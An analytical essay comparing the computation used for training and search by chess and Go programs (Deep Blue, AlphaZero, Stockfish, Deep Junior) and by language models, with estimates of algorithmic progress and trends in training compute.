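| The match and AlphaZero's chess training (totals) | 0.9–3.8 × 10^17 | 0.2–1.4 × 10^22 | 6,000–150,000 | How does learning chess from the rules compare with playing one match? |
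| Deep Blue and AlphaZero at play (operations/s) | 2–8 trillion | 56–344 trillion | 7–170 | How much faster was the later machine at the board? |
| One move by each (totals) | 0.4–1.4 × 10^15 | 0.3–2.1 × 10^16 | 2–57 | How much computation went into each move? |
| Deep Blue and AlphaZero at play (positions/s) | 200 million | 80,000 | 1/2,500 | Which machine looked at more positions? |

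## Whether computation spent on search can be set against computation spent on training

Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions to choose a move, and nearly all of that work had no further use once it had moved. Its 13 hours of computation left only the record of six games, whereas AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training left a network that can play any number of games. The ratio between the two totals, 6,000 to 150,000, therefore compares computation used for six games with computation whose result DeepMind could keep using.

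In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord likens the difference between training and search computation to that between a stock and a flow. A developer who improves a system by training it more does most of the extra computation once, whereas getting the same improvement by letting the system run for longer on each problem takes extra computation at every use. The contrast isn't absolute, because more training usually goes with a larger network, which takes more computation to run.

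### Training cost per game

Accountants compare one-off costs with recurring ones by amortisation, which means dividing the one-off cost among all the uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to trained systems and writes the total computation as

*C*_total = *C*_train + *N* × *C*_test,

where *N* is the number of queries and *C*_test the computation for each. If a query is a game of chess, the average per game is *C*_train/*N* + *C*_test.

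At 57 trillion operations a second for each TPU, AlphaZero's chess training took 9.2 × 10^21 operations. At one minute a move and 44 moves a game (Deep Blue's average game length), AlphaZero's match machine uses about 6 × 10^17 operations a game. At the faster setting used for its training games, 800 simulations a move, AlphaZero uses about 10^14 operations a game.

| Games played | Training per game | Training plus play, one minute a move | Training plus play, 800 simulations a move |
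|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 × 10^18 | 9.8 × 10^18 | 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 100,000 | 9.2 × 10^16 | 6.9 × 10^17 | 9.2 × 10^16 |
| 1 million | 9.2 × 10^15 | 6.1 × 10^17 | 9.3 × 10^15 |
| 100 million | 9.2 × 10^13 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^14 |

Deep Blue used 1.6 to 6.3 × 10^16 operations a game at its sustained speed, however many games it played. At one minute a move, AlphaZero always uses more, because its play alone takes 10 to 40 times as many operations. At 800 simulations a move, its average per game, including training, falls below Deep Blue's after somewhere between 150,000 and 600,000 games. Nobody has tested AlphaZero at that setting against Deep Blue, so this comparison doesn't account for playing strength.

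The answer depends heavily on *N*, which is determined by how people use a system and can't be worked out from its design. For a commercial language model, *N* is enormous. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, imagine 300 million people who each send one query a day to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If each query uses 1,000 tokens, training the model takes about a tenth as much computation as running it for a year.

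### The search inside AlphaZero's training

Most of AlphaZero's training compute went on search, although the formula treats training and play as separate kinds of work. The program ran its network about 800 times for every move of a training game. A chess game of 92 moves therefore took about 74,000 evaluations, and a Go game of around 200 moves took about 160,000. Each game supplied one training example per move.

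Silver and colleagues updated the network on 4,096 positions at a time, and these updates took only about 2.5 × 10^19 of the 9.2 × 10^21 operations in AlphaZero's training. Nearly all the rest was a shorter version of the search that AlphaZero used against Stockfish. In a one-minute move, the match machine could examine 4.8 million positions, 6,000 times as many as in a training move. The search in the training games counts as training because the program kept the results and adjusted the network to fit them.

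If DeepMind had made the same updates on recorded games, the total would have been only 2.5 × 10^19 operations. That is about 50 times AlexNet's training run and 65 to 260 times Deep Blue's match, whereas the actual total is about 20,000 times AlexNet's. A network trained on recorded games might well have been weaker, and the total would have left out all the thinking done by the players of those games. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes self-play as a way of substituting computing power for data, one that works only where competition between two agents can generate the data a system needs.

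### An exchange rate measured in Hex

Amortisation counts every operation equally, whether it occurs in training or in search, so it doesn't show how much search a longer training run can replace while the program plays equally well. Jones (2021) measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* for Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins.

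Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other, 1,024 games per pair, to give each an Elo rating, the scale chess players use. A program that plays Hex perfectly on these boards set the top of the scale. The largest training runs took about 10^17 operations, roughly what Deep Blue used in its match.

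All the networks had trained with a search of 64 positions a move. For the 9 × 9 board, Jones then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions a move. He found that each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search, down to a minimum of one position. At this rate, going from 512 positions to one would take about 200 times as much training compute.

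The result surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less computation than training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise.

This rate can be combined with the amortisation formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* assumes that the accuracy of a reasoning model depends on *T*^α × *S*^β, where *T* is training compute and *S* the computation per query. If Hex followed the same rule, Jones's rate would make α/β equal to log 15/log 10, or about 1.18. The cheapest way to reach a given strength over *N* games is then

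*T* = 1.18 × *N* × *S*,

so a developer should spend slightly more on training than on all later games put together. If chess had the same rate as Hex, AlphaZero's training run would suit a program that was going to play about 13,000 games at one minute a move. It played 100 against Stockfish.

The formula fails for Deep Blue because it has no term for knowledge that people supply. Deep Blue's training compute was close to zero, so the formula predicts that it could hardly play. Jones's rate therefore can't convert Deep Blue's search into an equivalent amount of training.

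Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended Jones's experiment and found that even in Hex, the rate at which training replaces search isn't constant. Among weak players, a tenfold increase in training replaced about a fortyfold increase in search. Among strong players, a fortyfold increase in training replaced only a thirteenfold increase in search, or about fivefold for each tenfold of training. Near perfect play, the trade-off disappeared because larger networks could not reach that level without more search. Jones's factor of 15 is best read as an average of rates that vary about eightfold.

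### A chess network without search

The closest thing to such an experiment in chess is reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tried to put the results of Stockfish's search into a network that doesn't search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This gave 15.3 billion labelled moves and would have taken one machine 8,864 days. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the labels. To play, the network rates every legal move in the current position and picks the one with the highest score.

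The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. It also tended to make little progress in won positions, because it rated many moves as equally good. In games on the site, the researchers therefore let Stockfish, which uses search, choose among the network's top moves when victory seemed certain.

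The researchers also ran a tournament that shows what search adds to a network. The ratings apply only within the tournament.

| Program | Without search | With 400 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | 2292 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | not tested |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Search added 693 points to the rating of AlphaZero and 566 to that of Leela, whose network was much stronger to begin with. This fits the pattern in Hex, though two programs are weak evidence of a trend.

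Playing without search still takes computation. A network of this kind performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, and Ruoss and colleagues use 79 tokens to describe a position and a move. With about 30 legal moves, that comes to 1.3 × 10^12 operations for each move played. AlphaZero with 400 simulations uses about 1.1 × 10^12 and was 171 points stronger. The network therefore saved no computation during play compared with AlphaZero at that setting, though it used 300 to 1,100 times less per move than Deep Blue.

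The network that learned from Stockfish's labels still took a lot of computation to train. At about six operations per parameter per token, 10 million updates on 4,096 examples each come to 5.2 × 10^21 operations, which is within the range estimated for AlphaZero's chess training. If Stockfish ran at 10 billion instructions a second, the search needed to label the data took about 8 × 10^18 instructions, only 0.15 per cent as much as the training. For AlphaZero, search made up more than 99 per cent of the work. A figure for training compute that leaves out generating the data would therefore be almost right for the network trained on labels, but several hundred times too low for AlphaZero.

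### How the rate changes with the method and the task

Villalobos and Atkinson compared several ways of exchanging computation in training for computation in inference (running a finished model). The table gives the largest factor by which each method could change the two amounts without changing performance.

| Method | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 | 5 |
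| Tree search in Hex | 40 | 40 |
| Pruning (removing the least important parameters) | 10 | 10 |
| Many attempts, with expensive checking | 10 | 28 |
| Many attempts, with cheap checking | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row applies to tasks such as programming, where a computer can test each attempt automatically. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in it, because they extended a curve over twice the range of the data. Chess has no such quick test, since a program can't find out whether a move was good without searching further.

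The strength a program gains from a given amount of computing time also depends on how it organises its search. Ruoss and colleagues entered two versions of Stockfish in their tournament. One searched each legal move separately for 50 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds in all, and the other spent 1.5 seconds on a single search of the position. The second was 224 points stronger. Silver and colleagues likewise found that AlphaZero gained more from extra search time than Stockfish did.

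With a fixed network or evaluation function, extra search eventually improves play less and less. The performance of each of Jones's snapshots followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. More training moved a program to a higher curve. Deep Blue's team could get a similar effect only by improving the evaluation function by hand.

Results from small games may not carry over to large ones either. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted curves to programs that learned Connect Four and Pentago, and found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero performed well below the best the curves predicted. If the curves apply to Go and chess, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better for the same training compute. But the games differ so much that the curves may not apply, and a larger network would also have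 examined fewer positions in the time allowed for a move.

### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, language models have been able to use more computation on a problem, somewhat as Deep Blue could by searching for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better with more steps. According to Ord, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old child could do in minutes.

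Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published results for models of different sizes. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

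The factor of 14 is close to Jones's 15, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. Jones trained all his networks himself with the same method, while Ruiloba Portilla had to compare models from different developers and dates. The factor of 14 also counts tokens rather than operations. A model with less training is usually smaller, so each of its tokens takes fewer operations. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as is commonly recommended for language models, the factor of 14 in tokens becomes about 4.5 in operations.

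Gains from longer reasoning also levelled off in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and they depended on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's, but the smaller model gained more on another test, tau2-bench.

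*Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that, on general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion while using a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning models wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. The extra computation was worthwhile only on open-ended tasks, where reasoning models reached or came close to the best accuracy for the computation they used.

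*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers used 106 models and fixed the computation budgets for training and for answering, so that a smaller model could make more attempts at each problem. In one comparison, a model with 37 million parameters had about 27 attempts and one with 455 million had about two. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smaller model succeeded 49.9 per cent of the time and the larger one 27.3 per cent. However, a problem counted as solved if any of the answers was right, which assumes that someone can recognise the right one. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, far below commercial size.

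*FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) describes stopping training early and making up the difference with extra computation each time the model is used. In its experiments, this cut training compute by up to 92 per cent without loss of accuracy. With the largest cut, a chart of training compute would show the model at less than a tenth of the level of a fully trained model that is no more accurate.

### Why playing compute is back in the count

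OpenAI's 2018 chart could leave out the computation used to run finished models because running a network like AlexNet more didn't make it better. By 2025 that was no longer a safe assumption. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks, including programming. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published the totals.

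Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, which follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers of most language models used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate that varies with the test, and it leaves out the extra tokens a reasoning model uses each time it answers.

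Much of this post-training resembles self-play, because the model has to produce answers before they can be used for training. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives timings for one such method, in which a small model learns to suggest ideas to another model that stays fixed. Each training step takes about 413 seconds, of which about 300 are spent generating answers, about 85 judging them, and 10 updating the parameters. As with AlphaZero, most of what counts as training consists of running models.

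Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks the total computation for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also leaves open how to count computation when a large model generates training data for a smaller one. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained raises the same problem, because the usual count for a final run would exclude all of Stockfish's 8,864 days of search.

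## How much computation the same strength of play needs

AlphaZero used more computation per move than Deep Blue, but it almost certainly played better chess too. Comparing the two amounts therefore mixes up how much computation each machine had with how well its program used it. These can be separated by comparing how much computation each program needs to reach the same strength of play. The ratio of those amounts measures the difference in efficiency between the algorithms.

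In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment of this kind. He attributes progress in chess to better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The last is hard to measure because programmers design new programs for far more computation than old ones had. Christiano therefore asks for two matches. In one, the old program runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter finds out how little computation the new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program runs on its own hardware, and the old one gets more and more computation until it can compete.

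The two answers can differ widely. In Christiano's illustration, the new program wins with 1 per cent of the old machine's computation, a factor of 100, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's computation. The smaller factor measures improvement at the job the old program was built for, while the larger also includes adaptation to new hardware.

Experiments like this need a scale for strength, and chess uses Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

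1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 per cent. A 200-point lead raises this to 76 per cent, and a 400-point lead to 91 per cent. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and only if a chain of games connects the two players.

### Deep Junior and the factor of 100

In early 2003 Kasparov drew a six-game match with Deep Junior, a commercial program running on an ordinary server. Many people have since repeated the claim that Deep Junior matched Deep Blue with a hundredth of the computing power.

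The claim probably goes back to two signal-processing engineers, Shaw and Richards. In *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded Digital Signal Processing Capability*, an abstract for a 2004 workshop, they name computer chess as an example of improvement through algorithms. At the same workshop, Anderson (2004), in *Amending Moore's Law for Embedded Applications*, gave the speed of Deep Junior's server as 15 billion instructions a second. The original calculation starts from Moravec's rating of Deep Blue, quoted as 1 to 3 trillion instructions a second, and uses 1.5 trillion to keep the arithmetic simple. Dividing that by 15 billion gives 100.

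A later draft on AI forecasting repeated the factor of 100 but gave Deep Junior's speed as 0.15 trillion instructions a second, which would make the factor only 10. Readers who checked the source found that the speed should have been 0.015 trillion, which is consistent with the factor of 100 that the source had calculated.

That factor still depends entirely on how one rates Deep Blue. The table divides several of the ratings by Deep Junior's 15 billion.

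| Deep Blue's rating (instructions a second) | Basis | Deep Blue ÷ Deep Junior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 trillion | The designers' 1995 figure per position, at sustained speed | 27–40 |
| 1.5 trillion | The rounded figure in the original calculation | 100 |
| 3.2 trillion | Moravec's own product | 210 |
| 2–8 trillion | Hsu's later figures per position, at sustained speed | 130–530 |
| 40 trillion | Hsu's peak figure, which Anderson also gives | 2,700 |

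Anderson's slides therefore imply a factor of 2,700, although the slides don't include that calculation. The 15 billion is also a peak speed, so if Deep Junior used only part of it, every factor in the table is too low. Anderson concludes that the contributions of hardware and algorithms may be difficult to quantify "even when all necessary data are available".

The claim that the two machines were equally strong is uncertain too. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, and Deep Junior scored 3. If half the games between equal players end in draws, luck alone typically shifts a six-game result by the equivalent of about 100 Elo points, and sometimes by 200. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes a planning estimate by the Deep Blue team that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 points. The two matches therefore can't rule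 out a difference in strength between the machines as large as a tenfold increase in speed would produce.

Some people thought at the time that newer programs had already overtaken Deep Blue. Diepeveen (2002), in *Is Deep Blue still considered better than Deep Junior ?*, a post to a computer chess forum, argued that software made fewer mistakes than it had in 1997, and that Deep Blue had blundered badly in its handling of pawns against Kasparov. If he was right, Deep Junior was stronger than Deep Blue, and the factor of 100 understates the improvement. But he judged from the quality of the moves, and Deep Blue never played again, so nobody could test the claim in a match.

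### A 2016 program at the speed of a 1990s computer

A much larger experiment was under way before Christiano asked for one. The 2020 post *measuring hardware overhang* describes how Hippke, a forum contributor, limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, could search. He ran 10,000 matches between the full program, slower versions of it and several older programs whose ratings helped to set the scale. He then used old benchmarks to convert each search limit into a speed in MIPS, and each speed into the year when a home computer reached it.

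Stockfish's rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's level, when it was limited to 68 MIPS. Intel's 486-DX4, a home-computer processor from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, a 1994 home computer with the right program could have played as well as Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him.

Hippke estimates that better algorithms brought a gain of 100 to 1,000 times, but he compares Stockfish with the best home-computer programs of the 1990s. Deep Blue ran at 2 to 8 trillion instructions a second, which is 29,000 to 118,000 times as fast as 68 million instructions a second (MIPS). Deep Junior's server was 220 times as fast as 68 MIPS. Deep Blue is a poor baseline for software progress because it lost so much of its speed in dividing up the work.

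A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), measured Stockfish's computation in positions per move, which avoids the conversion to MIPS. Hippke started from a published rating of 3302 for a computer that searched about 17.5 million positions per move. He then had Stockfish play against a copy with half the time, and kept halving the time for further matches. The table groups his results.

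| Positions per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 137,000 | 3205 to 2977 | 76 |
| 137,000 to 17,000 | 2977 to 2439 | 179 |
| 17,000 to 4,300 | 2439 to 1903 | 268 |

Stockfish reaches a rating of 2850 by searching roughly 83,000 positions a move, whereas Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion, nearly half a million times as many. The two programs appear to take about the same number of instructions per position, so most of the reduction in computation comes from searching fewer positions.

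The follow-up moved the date at which a home computer could have played at Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary programs of the day reached that level around 2006, so the lead from better algorithms shrank from about 15 years to about 10. However, the new date doesn't fit Hippke's own speed measurements very well. He lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds a move, the pace on which his starting rating is based, it would search 140,000 positions and play above Kasparov's level. At three minutes a move, even his 1989 processor, a 386 searching 1,000 positions a second, would search 180,000. The 1997 date fits only if the computer has about one second for each move. The number of positions needed is therefore more reliable than the year, which depends on the time assumed for each move.

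### Ratings, memory and preparation

Kasparov's rating came from games against people and Stockfish's from games against other programs. Few games connect the two lists, so 2850 on one may not equal 2850 on the other. A reader of the follow-up asked whether 2800 in the 1990s meant the same as 2800 today. Hippke replied that the ratings of the top 100 human players rose from about 2600 in 1970 to about 2700 in 2021, possibly because more strong players had entered the game, and that he didn't expect this to affect the comparison. His reply covers only changes in human ratings over time.

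Matches between versions of the same program also exaggerate differences. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke notes that Stockfish's developers found a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 by playing them against each other, while a list that includes many other programs shows a gap of 379. His 2021 ladder consists entirely of Stockfish playing itself. If it exaggerates by the same proportion, Stockfish would reach 2850 at about 22,000 positions a move instead of 83,000, and the gain from algorithms would be nearly four times as large.

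Hippke's 2020 test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, far more than a 1994 home computer had. This favored Stockfish, though he reports that memory makes a difference of only a few points. Databases of solved endgames, which now fill 140 terabytes, are worth about 50 points, but he left them out of the 2021 tests.

A modern program also benefits from computation done before the game starts. Stockfish's developers test changes to the program by playing thousands of fast games, and nobody in 1994 could have done this on the same scale. Christiano would prefer to exclude any knowledge that took more computation to produce than the old program's developers had available, or at least to measure its effect. Hippke's tests don't separate this effect, so some of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from computation done during development.

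In the 2020 test, Hippke also slowed down Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network program modelled on AlphaZero, and found that it performed considerably worse than Stockfish on slow machines. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish needed about half as much computation for the same rating. A large network might not even fit in an older computer's memory. The test also didn't count the computation needed to train the network. At Deep Blue's speed, a training run like AlphaZero's would have taken between 36 and 146 years, so the network could not practically have been trained in the 1990s, even if a Pentium could have run it.

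### Old programs on new computers

Hippke's test of a slowed-down Stockfish covers only the first half of Christiano's proposal. For the other half, Hippke wanted to run Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern computer, but he couldn't connect the old version to current testing software. He used Rebel 6 instead, whose series was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Rebel lost all 1,000 of its games against a current version of Stockfish. The gap is therefore very large, but its size is unknown, because a program that loses every game could be 1,200 points weaker or 2,000. To measure the gap, he would have had to give Rebel far more time or play until it drew a few games, and he didn't have access to a fast enough computer.

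In a test over a shorter period, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period. An eightfold increase in computation closed 189 points of the gap between the two versions, which is 50 per cent of the gap if it is 379 points and 30 per cent if it is 631. Hippke concludes that faster computers account for 30 to 50 per cent of the progress and better algorithms for the rest.

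A factor of 32 in eight years means the computation needed for a given strength halved about every 19 months. The factor of 220 between Deep Junior in 2003 and Stockfish 8 in 2016 gives almost the same rate, one halving every 20 months. The agreement is partly luck, because the two figures refer to very different strengths of play and come from different kinds of evidence. Stockfish 13 also evaluates positions with a small neural network, and the factor of 32 excludes the computation used to train it. All the games were fast, with 30 seconds or less for each side.

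The table from the follow-up helps explain why the choice of machine matters so much. Halving Stockfish's computation lowers its rating by 24 points at the highest level of computation in the table and by 268 at the lowest. A 100-point improvement is therefore equivalent to about 18 times as much computation on a fast machine, but only 1.3 times as much on a very slow one. In 2020 Hippke likewise found that Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrank at the speeds of 1980s computers.

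The shape of this curve also differs between programs. Houdini 3 (2013) still gained more than 70 points from each doubling at up to 4 million positions a move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at about 1 million. Hippke suggests that developers concentrate on the speeds at which they compete and test, and that nobody tries to improve play at much lower speeds. If so, the best possible program for a 1994 computer could probably beat Stockfish 8 on it, and Hippke's first test understates how much better algorithms for that machine could be.

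Rating lists can't settle how much computation a given strength of play needs, because they usually rate a program and its computer together. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best rating on a Swedish list for each year from 1984 to 2018. Progress was regular except in 2008, when the top rating jumped by as much as four years' normal improvement. The testers had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one with four cores, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, had joined the list at the same time. The average program gained about 120 points, and the jump in the top rating was larger than on lists with unchanged hardware by roughly the same amount.

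Outside chess, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, they ran 20-year-old programs on new computers and new programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware.

### Why a correlation gives computing power most of the credit

Thompson and colleagues come to a very different conclusion about chess, finding that differences in search speed account for 88 per cent of the variation in programs' ratings. They collected ratings and search speeds for 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to the rating against the logarithm of positions per second. Each tenfold increase in speed went with 242 more rating points. They attribute the remaining 12 per cent of the variation to other causes, such as algorithmic improvements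 that don't depend on computing power.

The researchers add that computing power's share implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This matters because computers and chess programs both improved year after year, so fitting a line to speed alone attributes to speed any improvement that happened at the same time. The experiments they cite show convincingly that extra computation makes programs stronger, but not how strong the programs of 2019 would have been with the algorithms of 1957.

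Hippke's slowed-down Stockfish is a direct test of the line. At three minutes a move, 83,000 positions come to about 460 a second, and the fitted formula then predicts

1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(460) ≈ 1720.

Stockfish's rating at that speed was 2850. For Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, the formula predicts 3090, which is more than 200 points too high. It predicts a gap of nearly 1,400 points between the two programs, though they are about equally strong. The formula works well for programs on the computers their developers chose, but badly for a program on a computer from another era.

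The ratings up to 2006 are based on games against people, and the later ones on the world championship for programs. Any mismatch between the two scales would distort the slope.

For Go, Thompson and colleagues found nearly the same slope, 246 points for each tenfold increase, but computing power accounted for only 49 per cent of the variation. That may be because a few new methods brought sudden gains. It could also reflect poorer data, since the ratings come partly from games in which the program received a handicap.

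### Playing Go with the methods of 2006

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of forecasts based on computing power, used Go to challenge the idea that computation can make up for old algorithms. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could build a professional-level Go program with several times AlphaGo's computation but only the methods known in 2006. If not, people in 2006 could not have predicted when computers would master Go from an accurate forecast of computing power.

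Forecasters who work from computing power reply that they don't assume fixed algorithms. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the main target of Yudkowsky's criticism, assumes that the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years. At that rate, the algorithms of 2006 would have needed 10 to 32 times as much computation as those of 2016 to match AlphaGo. Failure with several times AlphaGo's computation would therefore be consistent with the model, but failure with 1,000 times as much would refute it.

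No one appears to have run the test, but the available evidence favours Yudkowsky. The big advance of 2006 was Monte Carlo tree search, which at the time evaluated a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end. According to Thompson and colleagues, it allowed a Go program to reach the level of an advanced amateur, but only on a small 9 × 9 board. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, KataGo, a modern program that uses a neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single ordinary processor core with almost no search, while older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters.

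The same commenter also supports the other side, arguing that the methods in modern Go programs come largely from older research and that the change was faster hardware, which made neural networks practical. TD-Gammon had learned backgammon from self-play in the early 1990s. A researcher in 2006 with AlphaGo's hardware might have tried the same with Go, and might then have discovered the missing techniques. The answer could depend on whether "the methods of 2006" include everything published by then or only what Go programmers used.

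Christiano replied to the commenter that improving neural networks is different from improving tree search, but that progress in one is still some evidence about the other. He also said he knew of very few problems for which a sudden breakthrough had enormously reduced the computation needed after people had started to care about the problem. Go is arguably one of them, which makes it a harder test for forecasters than chess.

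### Language models and the question of scale

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) makes a similar estimate for language models, using a fixed error in predicting text instead of a fixed rating. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, more than twice as fast as the rate for Stockfish. The estimate comes from fitting a formula to published results, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the line for chess.

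In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains came from. They took their figure for the total gain from 2012 to 2023, 22,000-fold, from Ho and colleagues. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, these accounted for less than a factor of 10. According to the literature, innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10, so together the two groups account for a factor of less than 100, far short of 22,000.

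Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with different amounts of computation, and found that the transformer's advantage grew as computation increased. By extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The headline figure greatly overstates the pace of progress for small models.

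A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that two methods perform equally well with some small amount of computation, *C*₀. Above that, the old method's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.05) and the new one's to *C*^(−0.06). (These exponents are made up for illustration.) To match the new method at computation *C*, the old one then needs

(*C*/*C*₀)^0.2

times as much. At 100,000 times *C*₀ the new method saves a factor of 10, and at 10 billion times *C*₀ a factor of 100. A single conversion factor between old and new methods exists only if the two exponents are equal.

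In chess too, the saving from a better program depends on the strength of play and the speed of the machine. Stockfish 8's saving over Deep Blue, a factor of 29,000 to 118,000, applies at Kasparov's level. At a rating of 3300, where Stockfish needs about 17 million positions a move, nobody knows how much faster Deep Blue would have had to run, or whether any speed would have been enough.

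## What the comparison shows about trends in AI

Forecasters chart training compute mainly to measure how fast it is growing, and their estimates have varied. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Growth at the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase. When OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959, it found that training compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012.

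Sevilla and colleagues also found a break, which they place around 2010, but a slower rise after it. They separate a few very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, from the main trend. These models used about 100 times as much computation as the others, but the amount grew more slowly. The researchers picked the large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

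The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The table shows Epoch AI's annual growth rates and their 90 per cent intervals as doubling times.

| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known systems | 1959–2012 | about 2 years | not given |
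| OpenAI | Largest well-known training runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | not given |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 17–29 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems without the very large ones | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | since 2010 | 5.4 months | 5.0–5.7 |
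| Epoch AI | Largest language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.6–6.0 |

### How much depends on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is at the top of OpenAI's chart, so the slope depends heavily on how its computation is counted. Carey's total of 1.6 × 10^23 operations includes the games of self-play. Epoch AI also once listed the program above 10^23, but its table of notable models gives 6.5 × 10^20, about 1/250 of Carey's total. The table includes no explanation for the difference. It probably counts only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 0.3 per cent of the work. That share of Carey's total is 4.8 × 10^20, the same order of magnitude as the table's figure.

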